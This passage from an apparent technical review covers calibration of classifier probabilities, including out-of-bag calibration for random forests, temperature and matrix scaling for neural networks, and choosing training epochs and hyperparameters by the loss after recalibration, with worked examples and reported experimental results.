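To calibrate random forests on all their training cases, Boström (2008) used out-of-bag scores, which come from the roughly 37% of trees that did not train on a case, and compared a new map with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 34 data sets. For two classes, the new map is

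P = r + (1 − r)s if the score s is above one half, and P = (1 − r)s if it is below.

The map's only parameter, r, is chosen to minimise the Brier loss on the calibration cases. With r = 0.2, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.76. Fitting one parameter takes few cases, and in an experiment on artificial data, *Random Forest Calibration* found this map the most data-efficient of six. However, the map jumps at 0.5, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become 0.39 and 0.61, which matters if a decision threshold lies between 0.39 and 0.61.

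Johansson and colleagues tested out-of-bag calibration on 22 data sets with forests of 300 trees. To treat new cases and calibration cases alike, they picked one calibration case at random for each new case, scored the new case with only the trees trained without that calibration case, and left that calibration case out when fitting the calibration map. This keeps the Venn–Abers guarantee but uses only about 110 of the 300 trees for each new case. The accuracy gain reported earlier is therefore the gain of these smaller forests over full forests trained on two-thirds of the cases.

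Most users would prefer to score new cases with the whole forest, and the resulting mismatch with the out-of-bag scores is small if the forest is large. If each tree has a 30% chance of voting positive for a case, the vote share has a standard error of 0.020 among 500 trees and 0.034 among the roughly 184 that are out-of-bag. With a forest of 20 trees, the standard errors are 0.10 and 0.17. Because of the extra noise, out-of-bag scores separate the classes less well, so a map fitted to them is somewhat underconfident when applied to the whole forest's scores.

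*Random Forest Calibration* compared six calibration maps on 30 data sets. For five of them, including Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction, fitting the map on out-of-bag scores gave significantly lower Brier loss and log loss than fitting it on a separate calibration set. Park and Ho report a similar benefit from CaliForest (2020), a forest with built-in out-of-bag calibration. On two tasks with hospital records, it ranked patients as well as an ordinary random forest and was better calibrated on six measures.

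By contrast, when Alasalmi and colleagues fitted their near-isotonic map to out-of-bag scores in the small-data study, the forest's log loss on the mammography data rose from 1.556 to 10.12. It also rose sharply on the blood-donation, contraceptive and Titanic data, but it fell from 0.210 to 0.137 on the letter data and barely changed on the biodegradation data.

They do not explain the failures, but the four bad results came from the data sets with the fewest features, between four and nine. With so few features, many records may be identical. Suppose five of ten identical records are positive. The out-of-bag trees for a positive learn from the other nine, of which four are positive, and give it a score of about 0.44. Each negative gets about 0.56. This is the leave-one-out reversal again, within a group of identical records. Isotonic regression would merge these cases and give them all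 0.5, but the near-isotonic map can decrease, so it can fit the reversal and return extreme probabilities. If this explanation is right, the failures come from combining out-of-bag scores with a map that can decrease, and the ordinary maps in the other experiments were largely protected.

With very little data, the labels may be more useful for tuning than for calibration. *Random Forest Calibration* tested calibration sets from 2% to 100% of the training set's size on artificial data, averaging the results over 100 runs. Even at the largest size, an uncalibrated forest with tuned hyperparameters gave probabilities closer to the true ones than any calibration map did.

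## Temperature and matrix scaling for neural networks

Image classifiers usually train on far more labels than the small data sets in the previous section contain, but 5,000 calibration images are still few for 100 classes. With 100 classes, the simplest calibration map in common use has one parameter, and a more flexible one has 10,100.

### Overconfidence in deep networks

For each case, a neural network with K classes computes K numbers z₁, …, z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

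p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo and colleagues sorted test cases by confidence into 15 bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. Their expected calibration error therefore uses only the probability of the predicted class.

The small networks in the 2005 study were well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found large calibration errors on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes (4.6% against 3.0%). The ResNet still made better predictions on CIFAR-100. It misclassified 27.8% of the test images, against LeNet's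 44.9%, and its log loss was lower even before calibration (1.50 against 1.66).

The explanation that Guo and colleagues offer starts from the training loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the log loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a two-class network gives the same log-odds in favour of its prediction for every image, and is right about all the training images but only 90% of the test images:

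| Log-odds | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.349 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 10% |

Training pushes the network towards the last row, although the first row has the right confidence for new images. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss got worse. Stopping at the highest accuracy therefore tends to select an overconfident network, which is one argument for choosing the stopping point by the loss after recalibration instead.

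Guo and colleagues found higher calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, in networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They do not claim that any of these features causes overconfidence.

### One temperature for every class

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T before applying softmax. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and intercept. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an intercept.

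| Method | New logits | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | v_k z_k + b_k | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

In each case, the analyst keeps the network fixed and chooses the parameters that minimise the log loss on the calibration set.

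With logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 halves the logits and gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes their order, and a higher logit always means a higher probability, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

When there are more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. An image with probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 has a higher confidence than one with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, but at a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.47 and 0.52. A hospital that sends its least confident predictions to a doctor might therefore send different cases after scaling.

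At the best temperature, the logits satisfy a simple balance:

sum of z_y = sum of (p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K),

where both sums run over the calibration cases and y is each case's correct class. The right side is the total that the probabilities lead one to expect. An overconfident network expects too much, and raising T lowers that expectation until the two sides agree.

The table gives some of the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured.

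| Data and network | Classes | Calibration cases | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10 | 5,000 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 100 | 5,000 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Bird species, ResNet | 200 | 2,897 | 9.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% | did not converge |
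| News articles, averaging network | 20 | 2,259 | 8.0% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 9.1% |

Temperature scaling also lowered the ResNet's log loss on CIFAR-100 from 1.50 to 1.04. Vector scaling produced nearly the same multiplier for every class, which suggests that these networks were similarly overconfident across classes. Histogram binning, applied to one class at a time, raised the ResNet's classification error on ImageNet from 22.3% to 48.1%, probably because many classes received tied probabilities.

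Guo and colleagues note that the set used to tune hyperparameters can also serve as the calibration set. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it has little capacity to fit the noise in that set.

### Newer networks and fine-tuning

In later designs, higher accuracy no longer came with greater overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither relies on convolutions, the small sliding filters from which ResNets are built.

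Some newer ResNets also looked well calibrated, but after temperature scaling their calibration was similar to that of the 2017 ResNets. Their apparent advantage was mostly a better average level of confidence, which tuning one parameter can also achieve. The transformers and MLP-Mixer kept their advantage after scaling and lost calibration more slowly on blurred and otherwise corrupted images.

Neither model size nor pretraining (training on a large general collection before the task of interest) explained the difference. One ResNet's calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the number of pretraining images rose from 1.3 million to 300 million. Training for longer made the ResNets more accurate but worse calibrated. Within most families, larger models were also more accurate but had higher calibration errors. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters,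 but the families differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

Nearly all these classifiers were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on a particular task) does not always ruin calibration. The risk is probably greater with few labels, because a large model can soon fit them all, and after that it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. The bird classifier in the table above was fine-tuned on 5,994 images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers and in language models that answer multiple-choice questions: early versions were better calibrated, and later training added little accuracy but much calibration error.

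*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six language models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1. Putting the questions in a chat format raised calibration error by another 2.7 points.

The training objective also affects calibration. According to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning gives higher accuracy but leaves models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers gives better calibration but smaller gains in accuracy. One likely reason for the overconfidence is the reward. If it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model earns the most by always choosing the most likely answer, so training pushes that answer's probability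 towards 1. Scoring forecasts by their absolute difference from the label has the same effect.

A temperature fitted before fine-tuning may be wrong afterwards. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the quality of language models' confidence scores varied considerably with the number of passes through the fine-tuning data and the number of examples, which ranged from 100 to 2,000.

### Why matrix scaling overfits

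One temperature cannot correct errors that differ between classes. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 whose confidence in its predictions was nearly calibrated after temperature scaling, but whose probabilities for two of the ten classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperature scaling raised the class-by-class calibration error of a transformer on ImageNet from 0.025 to 0.037.

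A matrix can correct such errors, including confusions between particular classes. If a network often mistakes cats for dogs, a positive weight from the dog logit to the cat logit raises the probability of "cat" whenever the dog logit is high. But for CIFAR-100, the matrix has 9,900 off-diagonal weights, each linking one class to another, while a network with an error rate of 27.8% makes only about 1,400 mistakes on the 5,000 calibration images. With about one mistake for every seven weights, many of the weights will fit chance patterns in the calibration set.

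A standard large-sample approximation gives the cost. Fitting k parameters to n cases adds about

k / (2n)

to the expected log loss on new cases, compared with the best map of the same shape. With 5,000 cases, this is 0.0001 for temperature scaling, 0.011 for a matrix with ten classes, 0.02 for vector scaling with 100 classes and 1.01 for a matrix with 100 classes. The formula is unreliable when there are more parameters than cases, but the order of magnitude is right here. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, matrix scaling gave the CIFAR-100 ResNet a log loss of 2.56, against 1.04 for temperature scaling. It also raised the classification error from 27.8% to 38.8%, since a matrix can change the predicted class.

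Guo and colleagues concluded that any map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation. Kull and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic for 100 classes. They added two penalties to the log loss, one on the average squared off-diagonal weight and one on the average squared intercept, and left the diagonal weights unpenalised. For each network, they chose the strength of both penalties by cross-validation within the calibration set. Among six methods tested on 14 networks, the penalised matrix had the best average rank on log loss (1.6, compared with 3.5 for temperature scaling). Setting the off-diagonal weights to zero afterwards made almost no difference in six networks and made the results worse in the other eight.

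The same paper introduced Dirichlet calibration, which applies the matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the logits, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. With two classes, it is the same as beta calibration. On 21 data sets and 11 classifiers, most of them non-neural, it had the best average rank on log loss of the six calibration methods tested, though beta calibration applied to one class at a time did better for random forests.

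### Structured matrix scaling

Tuning the penalties costs time and asks still more of a small calibration set. The structured matrix scaling of Berta and colleagues uses fixed rules instead. It first fits a temperature and divides the logits by it. It then computes new logits

(1 + v_k)z_k + sum over j ≠ k of M_kj z_j + b_k,

and chooses v, M and b to minimise

average log loss + (K/n)(sum of v² + sum of b²) + (K(K − 1)/n)(sum of M²).

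If v, M and b are all zero, the second step changes nothing and the result is temperature scaling. The penalties are divided by n, the number of calibration cases, so they keep the map close to temperature scaling when n is small and weaken as n grows. With ten classes, the weight on the off-diagonal penalty is 0.9 for 100 cases and 0.018 for 5,000.

The penalties are equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which each parameter follows a normal distribution centered on zero. With ten classes, the standard deviation is 0.22 for the diagonal terms and intercepts and 0.075 for the off-diagonal terms. With 100 classes, these fall to 0.07 and 0.007, so the weight between two particular classes stays tiny unless the data strongly support a larger value.

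Temperature scaling comes first because the same change in a weight has a larger effect on larger logits. Without a common scale, the same penalty would restrict a confident network less than a cautious one. At this step, Berta and colleagues also apply Laplace smoothing to the predicted probabilities, because if the network made no mistakes on the calibration set, the fit would otherwise scale the logits up without limit.

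Berta and colleagues derive matrix scaling by extending their bell-curve argument to multiple classes. If the logits follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations in every class, matrix scaling is the correct map. If the spread or correlations differ between classes, the correct map also has quadratic terms, as in the two-class case. With K classes there would be K³ of these terms, or a million for 100 classes, so Berta and colleagues omit them.

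They tested the method on 65 tabular data sets, each with three test splits, using seven learners, including boosted trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. The table gives the average change in test loss over the 1,365 experiments.

| Method | Change in Brier loss | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
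| Vector scaling, structured penalties | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration, fixed penalty | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalties | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |
| Isotonic regression, one class at a time | −0.0026 | +0.1893 |

Extra parameters raised the log loss when fitted without penalties, but with penalties, each step up in flexibility lowered it. In a test that counted each data set once, structured matrix scaling ranked significantly better on log loss than every other method, while temperature scaling was not significantly better than leaving the scores unchanged.

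These calibration sets had already been used to stop training early for most learners and to choose each learner's hyperparameters from about 200 settings. Berta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting in the equivalent two-class experiments and point to the gains on the test sets. Those gains show that calibration still helped despite the reuse, but they don't show how much more it would have helped with fresh cases.

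For image classifiers, Berta and colleagues used the logits that Kull and colleagues published, so their results can be compared with those from penalties tuned separately for each network. The table gives the change in log loss.

| Network | Temperature | Structured matrix | Matrix, tuned penalties | Matrix, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | −0.023 | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.077 |
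| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.149 | −0.155 | −0.154 | −0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | −0.134 | −0.273 | −0.297 | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | −0.602 | −0.608 | −0.620 | +35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | −0.961 | −0.970 | −0.966 | +29.0 |

The fixed rules did about as well as the tuned penalties, so their main advantage is avoiding the tuning. Dirichlet calibration with a fixed penalty of 0.001 raised the log loss on all five CIFAR-100 networks, which shows that the choice of penalty matters a lot.

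For the deep networks on the two CIFAR collections, temperature scaling achieved 94% to 99% of the improvement from structured matrix scaling. For LeNet, it achieved 29% and 49%. Guo and colleagues were therefore largely right about the deep networks they studied, but their finding does not hold for every classifier. On ImageNet, where a full matrix would need a million parameters, Berta and colleagues tested only vector scaling. On both networks, vector scaling with structured penalties lowered the log loss by 0.002 more than temperature scaling did.

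### Choosing the default penalties

The penalty formula has its own settings, which are a weight for each group of parameters and exponents that control how the penalty depends on the number of classes and cases. Berta and colleagues first set all of them to 1, then searched for better values. They ranked the 65 tabular data sets by how much temperature scaling helped, used every second one for the search, and kept the other 32 as a control group.

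The best settings from the search beat the plain ones on the 33 data sets used to select them, but the two did about equally well on the control group. Berta and colleagues therefore kept the plain settings as the default. Tuning the penalties on one small calibration set would probably help even less, because it provides much less evidence than 33 data sets.

One general lesson from the search is that penalties that grow with the number of parameters in a group usually worked better than penalties that shrink with it. Kull and colleagues had divided their penalty by the number of parameters, which weakens the penalty on each weight as classes are added unless the analyst raises its strength.

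### The objection that each case has only one label

All the scaling methods above minimise the log loss. Huang and colleagues argue that proper losses such as this one are a source of poor calibration. A proper loss is smallest at the true probability only when averaged over the labels a case could have, but each calibration case has just one label. If an image has a 70% chance of showing a car, its label is either 1 or 0, and a flexible map can lower the loss by moving the probability towards that label.

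Their alternative sorts the predicted probabilities and takes windows of 200 neighbouring predictions. The loss for each window is the gap between the average prediction and the proportion of the predicted events that occurred. If each window contains one prediction and the gap is squared, this is the Brier loss. Across 15 image-classification tasks, the method reduced one measure of calibration error for the most likely class to 17% of its original value on average, compared with 38% for temperature scaling.

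Single labels make the average loss noisy but do not bias it. Among many images with a true probability of 0.7, about 70% have the label 1, so a map that must give all these images the same probability minimizes the average loss by giving them 0.7. A map can overfit only if it has enough parameters to give them different probabilities. Overfitting is therefore a much greater concern when training a large network, or when using matrix scaling without a penalty, than it is for temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues show that, with suitable penalties, even a matrix fitted by log loss can improve predictions on new cases.

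The comparison also changes the map and how it is selected, not just the loss. Huang and colleagues choose among several increasing maps, most of them more flexible than a single temperature, so part of the improvement may come from the shape of the map. They also select a different version for each kind of measure: one by its calibration error for the most likely class, one by its class-by-class calibration error, and one by its log loss.

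This matters most for the class-by-class results, where the method reduced the ImageNet transformer's error from 0.025 to 0.001. When 1,000 classes are equally common, a map that moves every probability close to 1/1,000 also has a class-by-class error near zero, and it can do this without changing any predicted class. Readers could recognize this useless map by its high log loss, but Huang and colleagues report log losses only for the version selected for log loss.

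## Choosing hyperparameters by the loss after recalibration

Temperature scaling corrects a network after training and selection, but the way the network is selected may need to change too. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy and log loss were best at different points in training. Keeping the version with the lowest validation loss might have meant discarding a more accurate network because of overconfidence that a single temperature could remove. The same conflict can arise when choosing a regularisation strength or the number of boosted trees.

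In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues trace the conflict to the two parts of a proper loss, calibration error and refinement error, which often reach their minima at different epochs (passes through the training data). The raw loss is the sum of the two, so the epoch that minimises it may minimise neither. They propose choosing the epoch and the other hyperparameters by refinement error alone, then using the calibration map to reduce calibration error.

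### Refinement error as the smallest loss after recalibration

This proposal requires estimating refinement error, which is defined using C, the rate of positives among cases with the same prediction. An analyst can't observe C when nearly every case has a different prediction. Bins help with two classes, but with 100 classes each prediction is 100 numbers, and hardly any two cases have predictions close enough to share a bin.

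Berta and colleagues prove a theorem that avoids C. For a classifier f and any proper loss,

refinement error of f = minimum over g of the expected loss of g(f(X)),

where g can be any function that turns one prediction into another. The calibration error is the expected loss of f minus this minimum.

A map g takes only the prediction as input, so it must give the same new forecast to all cases that share a prediction. Those cases are positive at rate C, and a proper loss has its smallest expected value when the forecast equals that rate. The best map therefore replaces each prediction with its C, and the loss of the forecasts C is the refinement error by definition. The same argument holds with more than two classes, where C is a list of rates, one per class.

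No calibration map can therefore lower refinement error, because applying two maps in sequence is itself a choice of g. A map that never merges two different predictions, such as temperature scaling, leaves refinement error unchanged, because a further map could undo it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this fact to attribute any fall in expected log loss after temperature scaling entirely to a reduction in calibration error. Isotonic regression does merge predictions, so it can raise refinement error.

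*V-ECE* (2026) uses the other half of the theorem and estimates calibration error as the loss before recalibration minus the loss after it. It also extends the idea to distances that no single proper loss produces, such as the average absolute difference between P and C.

### The procedure

With a finite validation set, an analyst can't search over all functions g. If every validation case has its own prediction, some function sends each prediction to the correct label, and the loss is zero for every classifier. Berta and colleagues therefore restrict g to a small family of maps, preferably the one the analyst will use for calibration anyway. For neural networks they recommend temperature scaling, which gives the following procedure:

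1. After each epoch, compute the network's logits for the validation cases.
2. Find the temperature that minimises the log loss on those cases.
3. Record the log loss at that temperature.
4. Repeat this for every hyperparameter setting, and keep the setting and epoch with the lowest recorded loss.
5. Use that network together with its temperature.

A training run of 300 epochs requires fitting 300 temperatures, so each fit must be fast. The log loss is convex in 1/T, so its slope never decreases and crosses zero at most once. Berta and colleagues find the crossing by bisection, halving the search interval 30 times. On their tabular benchmark, this method was faster than four existing programs and gave an equal or lower test loss.

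After scaling, the selected network's validation loss can't be higher than that of the network with the lowest raw loss, because both were candidates. This isn't guaranteed for new cases. The procedure also assumes that the analyst will calibrate the network. Without its temperature, the selected network may be worse than the one with the lowest raw loss.

In an invented example, an analyst compares the epoch 10 and epoch 40 versions of a network that distinguishes two equally common classes. Both versions classify 80% of cases correctly. At epoch 10, the network gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80. By epoch 40, it distinguishes easy cases from hard ones, and classifies 95% of the easy half and 65% of the hard half correctly. But all its log-odds are three times too large, so its confidence is 0.9999 on easy cases and 0.865 on hard ones.

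| Invented example | Epoch 10 | Epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Log loss, raw | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| Best temperature | 1 | 3 |
| Log loss after temperature scaling | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| Brier loss, raw | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| Brier loss after temperature scaling | 0.160 | 0.138 |

Epoch 10 has the lower raw log loss. Dividing the log-odds from epoch 40 by three gives correct confidences of 0.95 and 0.65, and epoch 40 then has the lower loss. Accuracy is the same for the two versions. The raw Brier losses are nearly equal, because the Brier loss penalises confident mistakes less than the log loss does. Berta and colleagues suggest the raw Brier loss as an alternative for people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch.

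### Confidence and expertise

To study why the two minima differ, Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression on artificial data. The features follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes, and the classes are equally common. The correct log-odds are then a weighted sum of the features, with weights w\*, while logistic regression learns weights w from the training cases. Berta and colleagues define the model's expertise as

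a = ⟨w, w\*⟩ / ‖w‖.

The numerator measures how well w aligns with w\*, and the norm ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights. Both account for the spread of the features. Doubling all the weights doubles the numerator and the denominator, so a stays the same. The error rate and the refinement error depend only on a, and both fall as a rises. The norm ‖w‖ is the model's confidence, and the calibration error is zero exactly when ‖w‖ = a.

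For example, a model with an expertise of 2 has an error rate of about 16%. If its confidence is 4, its log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and it gives a probability of 0.98 to cases that are positive only 88% of the time. Halving the weights, which is the same as using a temperature of 2, corrects every probability. The error rate stays at 16%, because only a better direction for w could lower it. If the classes are not equally common, the correction also needs an intercept, which temperature scaling lacks.

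Training does not force a model's confidence to match its expertise. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied an extreme case, in which the model has enough parameters to separate the training classes perfectly. As training continues, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. If training continued forever, the expected log loss on new cases would become infinite, whereas stopping early can bring it close to the best possible value. Early stopping limits overconfidence, but it also fixes the direction of the weights where training stopped. Rescaling the model's outputs after training adjusts its confidence separately, so the stopping point can be chosen for the direction alone.

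Regularisation raises the same problem, because a stronger penalty keeps the weights smaller but also changes their direction. Berta and colleagues calculated the calibration and refinement errors in the limit of many features and many training cases. In one example, with half as many features as cases and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the log loss after calibration by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 cases closely matched the theory. The predicted gain reached 25% in other settings, and it was large wherever the two errors reached their minima at very different penalties.

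Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first as the penalty weakens depends on the features. When most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually does, so the raw loss selects too strong a penalty. When there are a few good features among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. Berta and colleagues suggest that genetic data may behave this way. Choosing by refinement error therefore doesn't always mean training for longer or regularising less.

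### Image classifiers

Berta and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They held out 10% of the training images for validation, trained for 300 epochs and repeated each run ten times. They selected an epoch by each of four criteria and applied temperature scaling to the network from that epoch. The table gives the average test log loss after scaling.

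| Network and data | Chosen by raw log loss | Chosen by raw Brier loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
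| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Choosing hyperparameters by the log loss after temperature scaling, rather than by the raw log loss, lowered the test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and 1% or less on SVHN. Every column includes temperature scaling, so these gains are in addition to the gains from scaling itself. The CIFAR-100 gains are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, which are at most 0.008 on either side. For the networks on CIFAR-10, the intervals of the two criteria overlap.

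On CIFAR-10, the new criterion selected more accurate networks, with ResNet-18's accuracy rising from 94.6% to 95.1%, but choosing by accuracy or raw Brier loss did just as well. On CIFAR-100, the log loss and the expected calibration error improved, while accuracy and Brier loss hardly changed. Log loss is the most sensitive of these measures to confident mistakes, so the selected networks probably made fewer severe ones. A user who only needs the predicted class would have gained little on CIFAR-100.

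The size of the effect also depends on how the network is trained. Berta and colleagues report that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation change how calibration error develops. They removed weight decay to strengthen the effect in the training curve that illustrates the problem at the start of their paper.

*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) repeated its comparison of image classifiers, this time selecting versions by validation accuracy instead of validation loss. The conclusions about accuracy held, but calibration changed more, because the versions selected by accuracy had more extreme probabilities. Temperature scaling can correct much of this, which may be why selecting by accuracy did fairly well in the table above.

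*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) builds a similar division into training. It first trains most of the network to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart. It then freezes that part and trains the final layer with losses that penalise miscalibration. It reports good accuracy, refinement and calibration, but it changes the training losses, so it doesn't test whether choosing an epoch by recalibrated loss helps.

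### Tabular data

The tabular experiments use 196 data sets with 1,000 to 100,000 cases to train XGBoost's boosted trees, a simple neural network and the more elaborate network RealMLP. For each of five random splits, Berta and colleagues trained models with 30 random hyperparameter settings. They ran all training to the end, recorded every criterion throughout, and afterwards looked up which setting and epoch was best by each criterion. The comparison therefore uses the same models for every criterion.

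Choosing hyperparameters by the loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test log loss on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases than choosing by the raw log loss and then scaling. Berta and colleagues plot the relative change on each data set. Some changes are extreme because both methods have a loss close to zero on one data set, so the ratio between them means little. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after scaling.

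The raw log loss selected the earliest epochs on average, and accuracy selected late ones. Both log loss and Brier loss selected later epochs after scaling than before, as expected if overconfidence sets in while refinement is still improving. Choosing by the scaled log loss also gave better accuracy on average than choosing by the raw log loss, and on some data sets it gave better accuracy than choosing by accuracy itself. One likely reason is that accuracy is a coarse criterion on a limited validation set. With 1,600 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is one percentage point, and many settings differ by less than that.

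Results on smaller data sets were very noisy, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 labelled cases, which left 1,600 for validation. On larger data sets, the biggest improvements from the new criterion were much larger than the biggest deteriorations. A rough calculation shows why the number of validation cases matters. If the log loss varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the losses under two settings have a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of 0.015 with 160 validation cases and 0.005 with 1,600. An improvement of 2% on a loss of 0.5 is only 0.01, which is too small to detect reliably with 160 cases.

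The raw loss is subject to the same noise, but it also includes calibration error, which can differ greatly between epochs. Severe overconfidence can therefore be detected even with a small validation set. Once scaling has removed those large differences, the remaining ones may be too small to measure. The code is public, but no other team appears to have repeated these comparisons.

### One validation set for stopping, tuning and calibration

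The same validation cases were used to choose the epoch and the hyperparameters and to fit the final temperature. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) similarly uses a single 5% holdout, first to decide when to stop training an ensemble and then to fit its temperature. The new criterion adds a further reuse, because each candidate's loss is computed on the same cases used to fit its temperature.

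Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, so it adds little bias. By the approximation used earlier for matrix scaling, fitting a temperature to n cases makes the log loss on those cases too low by about 1/(2n), or 0.003 with 160 cases and 0.0003 with 1,600. The expected bias is also nearly the same for every candidate, so most of it cancels when the analyst compares them. Separately, picking the best of many candidates favors lucky ones, but this happens with the raw loss too.

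Berta and colleagues checked this with five-fold cross-validation inside the validation set. For each candidate they fitted the temperature on four fifths of the validation cases and measured the loss on the remaining fifth. This took more computation and did no better than using all the cases for both steps. But they report the check only for the 65 larger data sets, where theory predicts little harm from reusing cases, so it does not show how much the reuse adds to the noise on small ones.

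Isotonic regression would make the problem worse. Suppose a classifier's scores are pure noise and half of all cases are positive, so that no map can achieve an expected Brier loss below 0.25. Even then, isotonic regression finds apparent patterns. On n cases it fits as much noise, on average, as a map with

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

free parameters, which is about 5.7 for 160 cases. Its Brier loss on those cases would average about 0.241, while temperature scaling's would be about 0.249. The staircase usually has more steps when the scores are informative, and their number varies from one candidate to another. The bias therefore cancels less well in a comparison, and an analyst may pick the candidate whose noise happened to suit a staircase. The final calibration map would then contain that noise as well.

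*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports a closely related failure. The study used a rule fixed in advance to choose among several calibration maps by their log loss on the same 200 to 240 cases used to fit them. In both parts of the study, the chosen map overfitted. In one part, it had the highest log loss on held-out data, higher than with no calibration. In the other, the chosen map was isotonic regression, and the expected improvement again failed to appear. The study was choosing a map for a finished classifier, but comparing classifiers by their loss after isotonic regression risks the same error.

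A more flexible map is better when temperature scaling has the wrong shape. The loss after scaling then still includes some calibration error, so the criterion may reject a candidate for an error that another map could correct. Berta and colleagues consider isotonic regression an option for two-class problems outside neural networks, provided the analyst watches for overfitting. In their benchmark, however, it did considerably worse than temperature scaling for recalibrating XGBoost. They ruled out Venn–Abers prediction for this purpose because it was roughly a hundred times slower than isotonic regression. For small validation sets they suggest cross-validation, ensembles or penalised calibration maps, but they did not test whether these make the criterion reliable.

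### Choosing networks that will be averaged

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had already found that the network that performs best before post-processing is often not the best afterward. They studied temperature scaling together with two kinds of averaging. Weight averaging takes the mean of a network's weights over all epochs up to a chosen one. An ensemble averages the logits of separately trained networks, in this case eight.

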